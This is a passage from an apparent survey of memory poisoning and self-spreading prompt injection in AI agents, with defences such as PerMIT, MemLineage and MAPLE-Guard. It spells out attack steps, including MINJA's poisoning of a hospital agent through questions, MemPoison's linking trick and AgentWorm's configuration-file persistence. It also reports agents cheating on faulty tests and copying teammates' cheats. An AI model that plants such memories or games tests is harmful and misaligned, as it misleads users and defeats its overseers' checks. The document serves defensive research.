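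The tests covered 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four language models, with a simulated working week already in memory. On average, about 98% of payloads got into memory. The average activation rate, which measures how often the planted memory steered the agent's later behaviour, was about 60%. The study gives no separate rates for internal and external attackers, so it doesn't show how much inside knowledge helps an attacker.

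It does show that injected text is hard to detect when it is written as false facts or polite requests. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injection caught only 6% of these payloads, compared with 85% of those written as orders. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught none of either kind.

The researchers' own defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model score each candidate memory before saving it. In the middle of its three settings, the risk score is the type of content multiplied by one minus the sender's reliability, and the system rejects anything at 0.6 or above. An instruction has a type score of 1, and an untrusted sender has a reliability of 0.2, so an instruction from a stranger scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and is rejected. The same instruction in an internal email, with a reliability of 0.8, scores 0.2 and passes this test, so an internal attacker would have an advantage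 here. But contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so the attack in the researchers' own example, a stranger's claim that a colleague has a new address, scores 0.08, far below the threshold.

Unsurprisingly, this setting still admitted at least 70% of the payloads with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest setting, with seven criteria and a second judge, cut the average admission rate to 15% on three of the models but admitted 77% on the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a second check at retrieval brought overall attack success below 12% on the three models and to 20% on Llama, with little loss of usefulness. However, these attackers didn't know about the defence, and one who did could write payloads to suit its scoring rules.

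### What happens in a crowded memory

Planted text easily gets into an agent's memory, but the memory system may not return it later. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added a payload to a single tool result and let an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks. Four of the five memory systems kept some version of the payload in at least 97% of runs. But Graphiti, which stores a network of facts, returned it in only a third of later tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had saved the payload word for word but left it out of the facts it returned.

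The payload changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 15–46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tuned the payload to each system, the range rose to 30–71%.

In a further test, memories already held about 48 past conversations. The payload then affected 5.3% of later tasks in Memora, the highest rate of any system tested, and none in Letta, which had been among the most vulnerable. The payload had to compete with everything else in memory for retrieval. It still took effect at least once in 45% of Memora runs, because it had many chances in each run.

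This is consistent with the high rates in Trojan Hippo, because Das and colleagues measured only the conversation meant to trigger the payload, while Yang and colleagues counted all later tasks, including many to which the payload was irrelevant. A large shared store would presumably dilute a poisoned entry's effect in the same way, but its many readers would also give the entry many more chances to work. Both studies used single-user memories, so they don't show which effect is larger.

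### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence that outsiders plant such text in practice comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. The companies were all real businesses, including one that sold security products, and they worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

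Some companies put a button on their web pages that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate these buttons, so a website owner needs no technical skill.

Microsoft's count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour in its own Copilot. Unlike hidden text on a page, this planted text arrives in the user's own input box, so a defence that trusts whatever the user types may trust it too.

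Hidden instructions on web pages exist but are rare. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed about 12,000 injected instructions on 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Two other sources brought the total to 15,300. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. Many were defensive. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to identify AI bots. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations.

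Most of the planted instructions didn't work. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance reached 8% at most, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to 0.2–1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. This is a good reason not to flatten a page before the model reads it, which the extraction program in Forcepoint's example does. But the trials measured whether models obeyed while summarising a page, not whether they saved anything.

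Theft through poisoned memory is so far known mainly from researchers' demonstrations. Das and colleagues cite several against ChatGPT and Gemini. Habler describes one against the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the flaw it used has since been fixed. In November 2026, O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* still introduced memory poisoning as a technique that researchers were warning about.

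This is only weak evidence that few criminals use the method yet. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases typical of injections, so they would have missed a page that just states a false fact, the kind of payload Torres and colleagues found hardest to detect. A victim who calls the wrong travel company a month later is also unlikely to trace the advice back to a web page.

### Simple rules and what they break

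Das and colleagues tested four rules for memory. The success rates below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions, across the kinds of memory each rule applies to.

| Rule | Attack success | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80–100% | |
| Save only what the user wrote | 5–10% | Recalling the assistant's own earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing from a session that read the inbox | 0–5% | Remembering facts from emails |
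| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | Scattered losses that depend on the memory system |
| Block sending once a session has touched untrusted content | 0% | Replying to emails the assistant has read |

The last rule has a short proof. A session becomes tainted when it reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and everything it saves afterwards is also tainted. A tainted session can't send anything. The planted memory came from a session that had read the attacker's email, so it is tainted, and any session that retrieves it can no longer send. The proof assumes that the taint labels are never lost.

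With retrieved chunks, Gemini completed an average of 99% of harmless tasks without a defence. Under this rule, the average fell to 71%, and some kinds of task failed every time.

The two rules on saving are worse for a shared store than these results suggest. The Stripe lesson in the cq example came from a server's response rather than from anything a user typed. A store that refused all such observations would lose most of what agents have to share.

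### CaMeL and FIDES

More refined designs let the agent use untrusted data without letting that data control its actions. They build on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023. One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the text but has no tools. The first model refers to the second's results only by name, so it can pass them on without reading them.

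*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) describes two systems from 2025 as forerunners of its own. CaMeL isolates planning from untrusted data, attaches rules to each value about where it may go, and asks the user to confirm some actions. FIDES labels data by how trusted and how secret it is. It can hide a tool's result from the planning model or have a quarantined model answer questions about that result in a fixed format. FIDES has a formal model with a proof that untrusted data can't influence protected decisions, while CaMeL's designers left formal verification for later.

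These defences can make agents much less useful. Jiang and colleagues cite the AgentDyn benchmark, in which the tested versions of CaMeL had zero utility on automated tasks that change as the agent works. In such tasks, the next step often depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. They give no comparable figure for FIDES, but the blocking rule in Trojan Hippo applies a cruder form of the same labelling and shows where it tends to reduce utility.

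Ouyang and Hou raise a different objection to planners like FIDES. The labels apply while the agent plans, but they are lost when a model writes a new memory based on old ones. An attacker who can wait for the agent to summarise its notes can therefore get planted text into a memory with a clean label.

### MemLineage: following an entry back to its sources

Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage addresses this problem by recording the ancestry of each entry and checking that ancestry before the agent does anything sensitive.

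The writer signs each entry, and the system adds the entry's hash to an append-only log. Each entry also lists its parents, the earlier entries that influenced it, with a weight estimating how strongly each one did. To set the weights, the system can treat all parents alike, have a second language model estimate them, or examine the attention inside the model that wrote the entry, which requires access to that model's internals.

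Web pages, outside documents and messages from agents on machines the user doesn't control count as external. An entry inherits the untrusted label if every link on a path from an external source to the entry is stronger than a chosen threshold. This holds no matter how many sessions have passed or who signed the entry.

In Forcepoint's example, the hidden paragraph is external, and the agent's note about the travel company descends from it. A travel guide that the agent later writes from its notes also descends from it, if the note influenced the guide enough. The agent can still retrieve the guide and quote it to the user. But if the agent tries to pay the company, the gate traces the payment back to the hidden paragraph and blocks it. Besides payments, Ouyang and Hou's sensitive actions include writing files, running code and sending data over the web. The gate can sometimes repair a call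 by replacing a suspicious value with one from a trusted source.

The test compared MemLineage with two alternatives, no defence and signatures alone, on three types of attack. With no defence, all three succeeded. Signatures alone stopped one type but failed when the agent wrote the harmful entry itself or when a planted record of past experience misled it. MemLineage stopped all three. However, the test followed a fixed script without calling a real language model, so it shows that the rule works when the recorded ancestry is right but gives little evidence of how often the ancestry will be right.

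Recording ancestry is the weak point, and it gets harder with each step. In one test, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each further link keeps 70% of the previous weight, so the weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 catches the first four links but misses the fifth, so the entry looks clean from there on. Ouyang and Hou therefore recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower for chains of five steps. Lowering the threshold also causes more harmless entries to inherit the untrusted label because of slight outside influence.

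A small test of MemLineage used a live model and six banking attacks. Under normal settings, only one attack succeeded, even without a defence. When the agent was deliberately made vulnerable, all six succeeded with no defence or with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage.

The design suits a company whose agents all run on machines it controls. In a store open to strangers, nearly every entry would count as external because it would come from a machine the reader doesn't control. A coding agent could read the Stripe lesson, but the gate would stop the agent from running code that relied on the lesson.

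### PerMIT: showing the agent a handle instead of the text

PerMIT is stricter and doesn't need to estimate influence. Its agent can't read untrusted memory until someone approves the exact text. Only what the user has typed or confirmed counts as trusted.

As in Willison's design, there are two models. The protected model plans, talks to the user and chooses tools. The quarantined reader searches the untrusted memory but can't use tools. When the protected model requests something from that memory, it gets an opaque handle, a label that stands for the content without revealing any of it.

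Suppose a user asks the agent to send a contract to Dana, whose address is in a memory that came from an email. The protected model requests the address, and the reader finds it and returns a handle, which the protected model puts in the recipient field of the email tool. Before the email is sent, PerMIT stops at a gate and displays the exact address, its source and the user's original instruction. A person, a language model or both can then accept or reject the address. Seeing the source gives them a chance to notice if the address came from a stranger's message about a change of contact details. If they accept, the email goes to exactly the address displayed.

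Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees about this arrangement:

- **Action Integrity:** everything the agent passes to a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool, down to the last character.
- **Reasoning Integrity:** hidden text can influence the agent only through what the gate displays. Take two runs with the same starting point, user input and random choices but different untrusted memories. If the gate shows the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the agent's steps, tool calls and replies will be identical.

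They checked the core of both proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. The guarantees hold for any attack that works through untrusted content and for sessions of any length, provided that the system labels sources correctly, nobody alters stored content, and the gate displays that content faithfully.

PerMIT had no observed successful attacks on Trojan Hippo, whether the agent's own model or a smaller model checked requests at the gate. It also kept useful memory functions. These results depend on the gate rejecting bad requests. If the gate accepted everything, the attacker's address would reach the email tool, and Action Integrity would still hold because every value would have been approved.

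Trojan Hippo is also a fairly easy case for the checker at the gate, because the agent tries to email a user's tax details to an unknown address without being asked. A false but plausible fix for a programming problem would be much harder to reject, since the gate shows where a value came from but not whether it is true. The checker may also be a tired developer with the automation bias that Mozilla.ai worries about, or a language model that can be fooled by a politely worded lie.

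An approval also covers more than the person giving it may realise. It is limited to one exact value and one tool, but not to a particular task, purpose or time. If a user approves a supplier's address for a newsletter, the agent can later send a confidential contract to the same address without asking again. PerMIT's version for shared stores extends this by adding up approvals from different users until an entry no longer needs a check.

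## Hijacked agents that pass bad content to others

Text planted by an outsider can spread beyond a single bad entry in the store. If it hijacks an honest member's agent, it can make that agent pass the text on, and each newly hijacked agent may do the same.

In MemoryTrap, the Cisco attack on Claude Code's memory that Habler described to Help Net Security, the attacker's text also reached other places from which the agent takes trusted instructions. One poisoned memory could spread to other sessions, other users and subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for background jobs.

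### The cycle of spread

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, break the process into five steps:

1. An agent reads hostile text in a message, document or web page.
2. It saves the text, or a paraphrase, somewhere that outlasts the session.
3. A later session loads the saved text back into the model's input.
4. The agent puts a version of the text into a shared channel, such as a group chat or a shared store.
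5. Another agent reads that version and saves it, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a coding agent reads a web page and comes to believe that every fix for the payment system needs a certain download, and that every note about payments must repeat this rule. The agent saves the rule, reads it again during its next payment task and includes it in an entry it publishes. A colleague's agent retrieves the entry and saves the rule too.

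Zha and Wang argue that reading is more dangerous than writing here, which reverses the usual view of data integrity. Saved text does nothing until a model reads it, and then it can steer an agent that can act. Some agents run on a schedule and reload their task notes each time, so step 3 can happen without a request.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Morris II, an early experiment in which hostile text spread between email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved them when writing new ones. In a test of 20 hops (transfers from one assistant to the next), the text kept copying itself and doing its damage nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

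### When it grows and when it dies out

An outbreak grows if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average, and dies out if the average is below one. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calculates this average, called the reproduction number, from three quantities: how many agents a hijacked agent reaches per day, how many days it stays hijacked, and the share of agents it reaches that take up the bad content.

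Suppose a hijacked agent reaches five others a day, its owner takes two days to notice, and 20% of the agents it reaches become hijacked. The reproduction number is 5 × 2 × 0.2 = 2. After four rounds, the outbreak includes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 agents. If the owner notices after half a day, the reproduction number drops to 5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The expected total, including the first agent, is then 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

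These are averages, so early spread depends partly on chance. Even with a reproduction number of 2, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of the first agent's ten contacts takes up the content. Growth also slows once most agents are hijacked.

A shared store makes it easier for bad content to spread because one entry can reach every member. According to *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), content tends to spread when agents meet more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability that each contact succeeds. Even at a 2% success rate, just over 50 readers would be enough. The entry also stays in the store after the owner has cleaned up the hijacked agent, so the content can keep spreading until someone removes the entry.

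Agents that rarely start harmful behaviour may still continue it. Wu and colleagues tested four models on 20 simulated jobs. On normal tasks, the models took a prohibited action 0–5% of the time. When told to continue an unfinished job in which an earlier agent was about to take that action, they took it 40–95% of the time, which was 5–45 percentage points higher than when they were asked for it directly. The test used a single handover, with unfinished jobs written by a model whose safeguards had been weakened, so it measures whether an agent continues harmful behaviour but not how far that behaviour would spread among agents.

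### Worms in the laboratory

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with over 40,000 active installations, on a closed test network. The attack tries to insert text into a configuration file that the agent loads at every start. They counted it as successful only if the agent saved the text, carried out its command after a restart and passed the text on.

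The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with success rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Malicious add-ons recommended by the hijacked agent worked most often, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Once the text was in the file, no agent removed it during five restarts.

Zhang and colleagues also let 90 chains run for up to five hops. Chains using add-ons averaged 4.8 hops and those using web pages 4.1, because each new victim received an exact copy. Chains using direct messages averaged 3.0, because the models reworded the text at each step, so an order from a coordinator might turn into a suggestion from a peer. The paper's default model, MiniMax-M2.5, was the easiest to hijack, so chains would probably be shorter with the other models.

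The paper multiplies the 84% success rate by an assumed five contacts per cycle to get a reproduction number of 4.2, and projects that an outbreak could reach most of 40,000 agents. Nobody observed such an outbreak. The projection also treats every contact as a full attack, which in the experiments meant up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each.

In May 2026, Zha and Wang studied three agent frameworks, which they did not name while the maintainers worked on fixes. In each framework, one message from an ordinary account started a three-hop chain without further human action. Another three-hop chain crossed from one framework to another. An agent with few permissions also got a more powerful one to carry out the attacker's instructions. Most of the results show only whether an attack worked. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini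 2.5 Flash, but not the number of trials.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a September study of memory-hopping attacks, tests a harder case. Each simulated user has a personal assistant with a private memory, and the assistants can't message each other. They only read and write files that their users exchange. In the main version, a hijacked assistant sends each new file to the attacker's server, which puts a clean copy of the hostile text into it. The researchers ran 36 simulated workplaces and social groups twice per model, starting with one poisoned file each time:

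| Model | Assistants that took up the attacker's goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

Most DeepSeek chains stopped only because the simulation ended. Chains with GPT-5.6 Luna often died out before then, and about half of the remaining chains ended every two hops.

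In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants with Luna and 90–100% with DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. Assistants hijacked early on infected 1.3–2.1 others on average, so the growth condition held at first. But 53% of hijacked assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transfers. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 of the 60 time steps. The researchers designed the sharing patterns so that every assistant could receive the text through several files, and a real office may have fewer such paths.

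The attack was much weaker without the outside server. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full attack took hold in 21% of assistants, and only 12% of runs reached a third hop. This was mainly because hijacked assistants often left the hostile text out of the files they wrote.

Stronger models may mainly make such attacks more expensive to develop. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find a version that spread with Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost.

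### MAPLE-Guard

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard meant to break the cycle. It checks an entry when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory (promotion), and when another agent tries to reuse it.

The guard gives each entry a risk score from 0 to 1, using fixed rules rather than a language model. The score combines eight signals, including the entry's source, the agents it has passed through, and phrases that claim authority or push a particular answer. Source and history together make up 44% of the score.

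An entry must score below 0.48 to be retrieved and below 0.34 to be promoted. An entry that scores 0.40 and breaks no other rule can therefore stay in its writer's private memory, but if the agent tries to share it, the guard quarantines it. The entry then stays on record, but agents can't retrieve it.

In the tests, the attacker controlled three of the eight agents in each team. Xiong and colleagues compared the guard with several defences, including PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector that they adapted to screen memories at retrieval. They measured success as the share of tasks in which enough agents gave a correct answer after three rounds. They measured damage as the share of the other five agents' final answers that were wrong and were given after the agent had retrieved a poisoned memory.

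| Benchmark and model | PIGuard success | MAPLE-Guard success | PIGuard damage | MAPLE-Guard damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen | 72.2% | 89.5% | 22.8% | 0.3% |
| MMLU, Gemma | 14.7% | 56.2% | 55.6% | 5.8% |
| LongMemEval, Qwen | 79.1% | 74.3% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| LongMemEval, Gemma | 55.4% | 42.3% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 99.4% | 99.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| AppWorld, Gemma | 24.8% | 95.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
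| CSQA, Qwen | 50.2% | 79.5% | 11.0% | 23.6% |
| CSQA, Gemma | 78.5% | 78.7% | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| InjectAgent, Qwen | 95.6% | 98.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| InjectAgent, Gemma | 60.5% | 33.3% | 32.3% | 56.1% |

With Gemma, PIGuard did better on both measures on InjectAgent, a test of tool use. It also had higher task success with both models on LongMemEval, which tests memory over long user histories. On CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, it led to less damage with Qwen but also much lower task success. Combining the two defences on LongMemEval with Gemma raised task success to 69.6%, higher than either achieved alone, with damage of 1.7%.

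MAPLE-Guard's results probably overstate how well it would work in a company. After each task, the guard uses the benchmark's answer key to check whether the team was right, then adjusts its trust in the memories used. Few real tasks come with an answer key. In a separate AppWorld test, removing this feedback lowered success from 88.4% to 67.7% and raised damage from 0.1% to 16.3%. The guard also helped little in larger teams, reducing damage only from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50 agents. It needs accurate records of where each memory came from, and the attackers in the tests didn't know it was there.

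### Bad habits that spread without an attacker

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents can spread bad practices without hostile instructions. The 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, used programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The rules told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Some cheated anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

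7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions and told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. Later, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but their code stayed in the record. Of the 172 agents that saw the code, 59 cheated. A cheat can therefore spread as a working method even when the record marks it as unacceptable.

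Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and no labels on anyone's work. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%.

The effect depended on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the large networks, every agent followed the rules on a second problem. The habit carried over poorly through written notes. A new agent that received only another agent's notes cheated 39% of the time when the notes' author had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% when the author had seen an empty record. All the tasks were programming problems that no honest agent could pass, unlike most everyday work.

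Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the intrusion, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research that counted roughly 1,200 participants, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behaviour spread from agent to agent, but says it is unclear how strong this effect was, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

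A threat model that lists only hostile parties would miss Vaid's cheating agents, which submitted work under their own names, with no stolen keys or planted instructions. In a store like cq, agents might confirm a bad shortcut because it made their tests pass, which would raise the shortcut's confidence score. A team should therefore assume that some bad entries will come from honest members, and check whether each defence would stop them whatever the writer's motive.

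### Containing the spread

Agents should keep new memories private by default, so that one mistake doesn't immediately reach everyone. The same default should apply to unintended channels. Wu and colleagues showed that two supposedly separate containers running a coding agent could exchange data over a default network, and that turning off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer. But private memory isn't enough if agents read each other's files, as the memory-hopping study shows.

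The promotion check is the most valuable of MAPLE-Guard's four gates, at least on LongMemEval. Removing it reduced task success from 73.6% to 60.0% and raised damage from 0.9% to 14.5%, more than removing any other gate. For code, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Checking memories before the assistant saves them can also help. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user caught every hijacked memory from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories.

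Limits on what an agent automatically re-reads stop saved text from regaining control of it. Zha and Wang propose barring an agent from loading any file that contains text from an untrusted source, or anything derived from such text, while the agent can take risky actions. When an agent has to read something new from outside, the system allows the read but blocks risky actions afterwards. They prove that these rules together prevent a worm from spreading if the system checks every read and never loses track of untrusted content.

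The rules blocked every attack tested on one framework, but the paper gives no figures for their effect on ordinary work. In a shared store, they could disrupt ordinary work even more than MemLineage does, because the actions they block include writing to shared memory as well as running commands. A milder rule would let agents retrieve shared entries when a task needs them but would bar automatic loading at startup.

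A sandbox can protect an agent's own configuration. In OpenClaw, it reduced AgentWorm's success to zero because changes to the configuration file disappeared at the end of the session. Blocking commands alone stopped the harmful commands from running, but 70% of agents still passed on the worm's text. A sandbox can't stop an agent from publishing a bad entry in a store it has permission to use.

Written warnings are easy to add but unreliable. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to the ideologies they tested. But the strongest of three sets of written rules cut AgentWorm's success rate only from 65% to 37%. AgentWorm may have been harder to resist because its text looks like routine setup, whereas the ideologies were often strange and dramatic.

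When prevention fails, quarantine has to cover the bad entries as well as the agent that wrote them. Otherwise a cleaned agent can read an old file and be hijacked again. Rejected entries should also be hidden from other agents, although Vaid didn't test whether this stops the spread. Adding a note to an accepted cheat saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance only reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

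It is harder to find everything other agents have built on a bad entry. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found plenty of work on keeping bad content out and containing it locally, but little evidence on repairing what agents had derived from it.

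## Members who misuse their own access

Unlike the owner of a hijacked agent, a dishonest member does harm on purpose. They can read entries that have nothing to do with their work, write false ones, or approve an entry many times through accounts that seem to belong to different people. Each abuse needs its own defence, because a member with almost no read access can still write a convincing false entry, and strict review of new entries achieves little if one person controls most of the reviewer accounts.

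### Reading more than the job needs

The simplest shared store lets every agent read everything. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower rule for organisations where several people share several agents.

The rule relies on two permission graphs. One links each user to the agents they may call. The other links each agent to the resources it may use, such as a database or a search tool. Administrators can change both graphs at any time. Each entry has a permanent record of when it was created, for which user, by which agents and with which resources.

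When agent *a* works for user *u* at time *t*, it may retrieve an entry *m* only if both of these conditions hold:

- A(*m*) ⊆ A(*u*, *t*): the user may currently call every agent that helped create the entry.
- R(*m*) ⊆ R(*a*, *t*): the agent may currently use every resource that went into the entry.

One of the paper's experiments has a market researcher, a financial analyst, a logistics lead and a strategy director, with four specialised agents. Only the director may call all four. For a worked example, suppose the analyst may call the finance agent and the market agent. The finance agent may use the sales forecasts and the market database, but the market agent may use only the market database. The analyst asks about next year's sales in Germany, and the store has three relevant entries:

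| Entry | Created by | Resources used | Can the finance agent retrieve it for the analyst? | Can the market agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German demand | Market agent | Market database | Yes | Yes |
| Expected revenue | Market and finance agents | Market database, forecasts | Yes | No, it may not use the forecasts |
| Shipping costs | Logistics agent | Carrier prices | No, the analyst may not call the logistics agent | No, for the same reason |

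Even the director couldn't get the shipping costs from the finance agent, because that agent isn't allowed to use the carrier prices. The director would have to ask the logistics agent.

Sharing under such rules cut calls to outside resources by up to 61% in a test with five users who had full access and asked many of the same questions. In another test, where permissions changed over time, users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to. But none of the experiments included a user who was trying to misuse their access.

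The main limitation is that members are allowed to see more than they need. An analyst with access to every market entry can collect them all in an afternoon. A store can cap how many entries it returns per question, but a patient member can ask more questions, so the store would also need limits and alerts on each member's total.

The rule also depends on complete records. If a user types salary figures into a chat and the agent saves them without using any resource, R(*m*) is empty, and an empty set passes the second test for every agent. The figures then stay confidential only if the system saves them privately or removes them before sharing. In the experiments a language model did this clean-up, and Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that such models occasionally breach policy. A similar problem arises when an agent answers from an old entry without opening the database again. Unless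 the new entry inherits the old one's sources, it can contain confidential numbers while its record doesn't list the database they came from.

*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses security levels instead. An agent may read an item if the agent's level is at least as high as the item's. This is easier to administer, but a single ranking can't keep finance and personnel staff of the same rank out of each other's files. The defence also weakened under repeated attempts. In a test with six agents and one attacker seeking private information, it succeeded 81% of the time at turn 5 but only 55% at turn 50. Without it, the rates were 34% and 28%.

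### Poisoning a store by asking questions

In many systems, members can't write to the shared memory directly. The agent saves each question together with the reasoning it used to answer, then retrieves similar cases as examples to follow. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that ordinary questions are enough to poison such a memory. Their attack, MINJA, could work like this in a hospital:

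1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a note that A's data is now saved under patient B.
2. The agent accepts the note, looks up patient B, and writes in its reasoning that A's data is saved under B. The system stores the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks more questions about A with a shorter note each time. The agent copies its earlier reasoning, so it needs less prompting. Eventually the stored question looks entirely normal, and only the reasoning contains the lie.
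4. A doctor asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the attacker's cases as examples and returns patient B's prescriptions.

Dong and colleagues tested agents that handle medical records, online shopping and general questions. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the planted records led to the intended faulty reasoning 76.8% of the time. In their model, the agent decides whether to save a record based on feedback from the user who asked, so attackers can approve their own poisoned records.

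These conditions favoured the attacker. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical records agent. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. Success fell to 6.7% and 0% when the memory already held six genuine cases, two of them about the same patient. GPT-4o-mini usually received the genuine cases instead of the poisoned ones. Llama still received the poisoned cases but followed the genuine ones.

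The test used only one pair of patients, one final question and 50 wordings of the attacker's note, and the agent judged similarity by spelling, not meaning. The protection also depends on good entries on the same subject, which a store won't always have. For example, a newly admitted patient has no earlier cases, and agents using a store like cq are most likely to need help with obscure problems that few others have written about.

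Newer memory systems add another obstacle by extracting facts from a conversation and rewriting them before saving. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these systems, each with 2,000 harmless entries already in memory. MINJA's success rate was only 1–26%, partly because the systems dropped parts of its long chains of reasoning or split them up.

This is not a reliable defence, because the researchers' own attack succeeded 77–95% of the time on the same systems with a single message. The attack uses a made-up term that looks like a proper name and ties it to the false claim in one sentence, so that the system keeps them together. Models also tend to leave names unchanged when they rewrite text. Without the linking sentence, success on one system, Mem0, fell from 91–95% to zero.

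The attack works only if the victim's question contains the invented name. The attacker could put the name in a document that the victim will ask the agent to summarise. The attack is well suited to workplace assistants such as Claude Tag, where one agent serves everyone in a Slack channel and builds a shared memory from their messages.

### Hiding a lie in a team's success

A dishonest member can also plant a lie while helping colleagues get something right. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) describes one such attack, called MIMPA.

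In their experiments, three agents answer multiple-choice questions. Each agent answers alone, reads the other two answers and then revises its own. The majority answer becomes the team's answer. The team works through ten questions and then a target question. In the basic version of the memory, the system saves the whole discussion whenever the team gets a question right. Before each new question, all three agents receive the three saved discussions most similar to it, with a note that the team reached a verified successful outcome.

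One of the three agents is malicious. It knows the target question in advance and which wrong answer it wants, but it doesn't know the right answer. It can't edit the memory or the other agents' messages. It picks up to three of the ten earlier questions that resemble the target, answers them correctly and adds a paragraph with three parts:

- a description of the target question
- a "correction" that supports the wrong answer
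- a restriction saying that the correction applies only to questions that fit the description

The restriction stops the lie from spoiling the current answer, so the discussion is saved. It also makes the lie more persuasive later, probably because the other agents accept it as a narrow exception to what they know. When the target question arrives, the malicious agent points out that the question fits the description and urges the others to apply the correction.

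Ahn and Chang used 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro needs careful reasoning, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams. The attack success rate is the share of questions the team answered correctly without an attack but answered with the attacker's choice under attack. These are the rates for GPT-5.4 nano:

| Test | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
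|---|---|---|---|
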